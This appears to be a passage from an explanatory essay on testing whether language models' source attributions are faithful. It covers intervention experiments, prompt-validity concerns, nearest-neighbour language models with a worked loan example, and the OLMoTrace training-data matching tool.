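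Afendulev and colleagues studied how models produce these reports. A language model stores vectors for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers let a model answer a question, changed some of the stored vectors, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document's vectors never changed the report. Replacing the vectors for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document changed it every time, even though the words were the same.

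The reports thus depended on information stored while the model produced the answer, not on a new comparison between the answer and the document. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs with the expected answer and report, and they caution that the stored vectors may record that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. When given a document that named Paris as the capital, the models reported that their answer came from it, although they also answered "Paris" without it. Under Zhou and colleagues' test, this would count as a false credit.

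Legal reasoning is a harder setting because lawyers expect a cited precedent to support the conclusion. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave open models excerpts from American court decisions and asked which of five statements described what a cited case had decided. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the models' choices in at most 21.7% of excerpts, and one model never changed its choice. The name therefore rarely mattered in the roughly 30 excerpts tested per model. The result is weaker evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because the rest of the excerpt stayed in the prompt and may have been enough to identify the right statement.

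### Whether an altered prompt is a fair test

Removing a retrieved file may leave a prompt unlike anything the model saw in training, and the answer may then change because the prompt is strange, not because the file mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires both agreement and validity. Agreement means that an explanation's scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs used in the test.

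Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, and their definition suits the company's own model, Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in masked tokens. Most language models have no such mask. Even for a model that has one, an input can contain a pattern of masks unlike those in its training data. The usual training procedure masks each token independently, so it would almost never mask a whole file and leave all the text around it readable.

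Some edits are more likely than others to test the model under unusual conditions. Removing one file probably leaves an ordinary prompt, since searches often return different numbers of documents. ContextCite deletes about half the sentences in each trial, which can leave a "he" or a "therefore" with nothing to refer to. Changing the outcome in one of two documents about the same loan creates a contradiction, and the assistant's response may depend more on how it handles contradictions than on how it used the original file. Afendulev and colleagues' transplants combine vectors from different runs, so they produce internal states the model wouldn't reach by reading a prompt.

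How much this objection matters depends on what the bank claims in its letter. If the bank claims that the assistant would have refused the applicant had the search not found the file, it should run the prompt that the assistant would then have received. The search would probably have returned the next most similar file, so the test should replace the original file with that one. The assistant's output for this prompt settles the claim, even if the prompt is unusual. If the bank claims that the assistant based its recommendation on the file, it also has to rule out that any comparable edit would have had the same effect.

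Harmless edits provide a baseline for judging the effect of deletions. In another of their experiments, Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether the facts of a case violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Asking about a different article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, but rewording the question changed it in 14% to 23%. If paraphrasing a bank's files reversed recommendations as often as deleting them did, the deletions would be weak evidence that the assistant used the files' contents.

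### Cases that enter the output by a formula

Nearest-neighbour language models keep retrieved cases out of the prompt and add their effect to the output directly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a collection of text and stored, for every position, the embedding of the preceding text together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the k stored embeddings nearest to the current one. If neighbour i is at squared distance dᵢ, it gets the weight exp(-dᵢ), and

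p_neighbours(y) = (total weight of neighbours followed by token y) / (total weight of all neighbours).

The system then mixes this with the original model's probability:

p(y) = λ p_neighbours(y) + (1 - λ) p_model(y).

On a collection of Wikipedia articles, λ = 0.25 worked best, with 1,024 neighbours per token. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12.

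Suppose such a system must complete "The bank's decision is" with "grant" or "refuse" for the applicant at 5.4, and that its embeddings are the credit scores. The three nearest cases are at 5, 3 and 8, with squared distances of 0.16, 5.76 and 6.76. Their weights are 0.852, 0.0032 and 0.0012, so the neighbours give "grant" a probability of 99.6%. If the original model gives it 40%, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.996 + 0.75 × 0.4, or about 55%. Without case 5, the neighbours' probability falls to 27% and the mixture's to 37%, so the system would write "refuse".

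The bank can state case 5's part in this calculation exactly, without a surrogate or a report from the model. But with λ = 0.25, even unanimous neighbours can't make "grant" the likelier word if the original model gives "refuse" more than two thirds of the probability. Three quarters of the mixture comes from that fitted-weight model, whose output the formula doesn't explain. In Khandelwal and colleagues' main experiment, the model had also been trained on the stored text, so, as with a wrapper box, deleting a case would not have removed all of its influence. A complete account would also be too long to read, because it would include up to 1,024 neighbours for each token of an answer.

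### Matching the output to training text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches a language model's training data after the model has written its answer. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 2. The search takes about four and a half seconds per answer because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

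In one example, the model solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found a step of its calculation verbatim in the training data. This shows that the model had an opportunity to learn the step from that document, but not that it would have failed without it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. A document can contain the same words and still be wrong, or use them in a context that changes their meaning.

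The warning is easy to overlook because a long verbatim match looks like proof of copying. The same researchers present the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned certain phrases, and they chose exact matching partly because they assumed that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential. The assumption is reasonable for choosing which documents to examine first, but testing it would require training a model without them.

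A missing match is weak evidence that a model did not learn from a document, because the model can reproduce what it learned in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the matching text into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.
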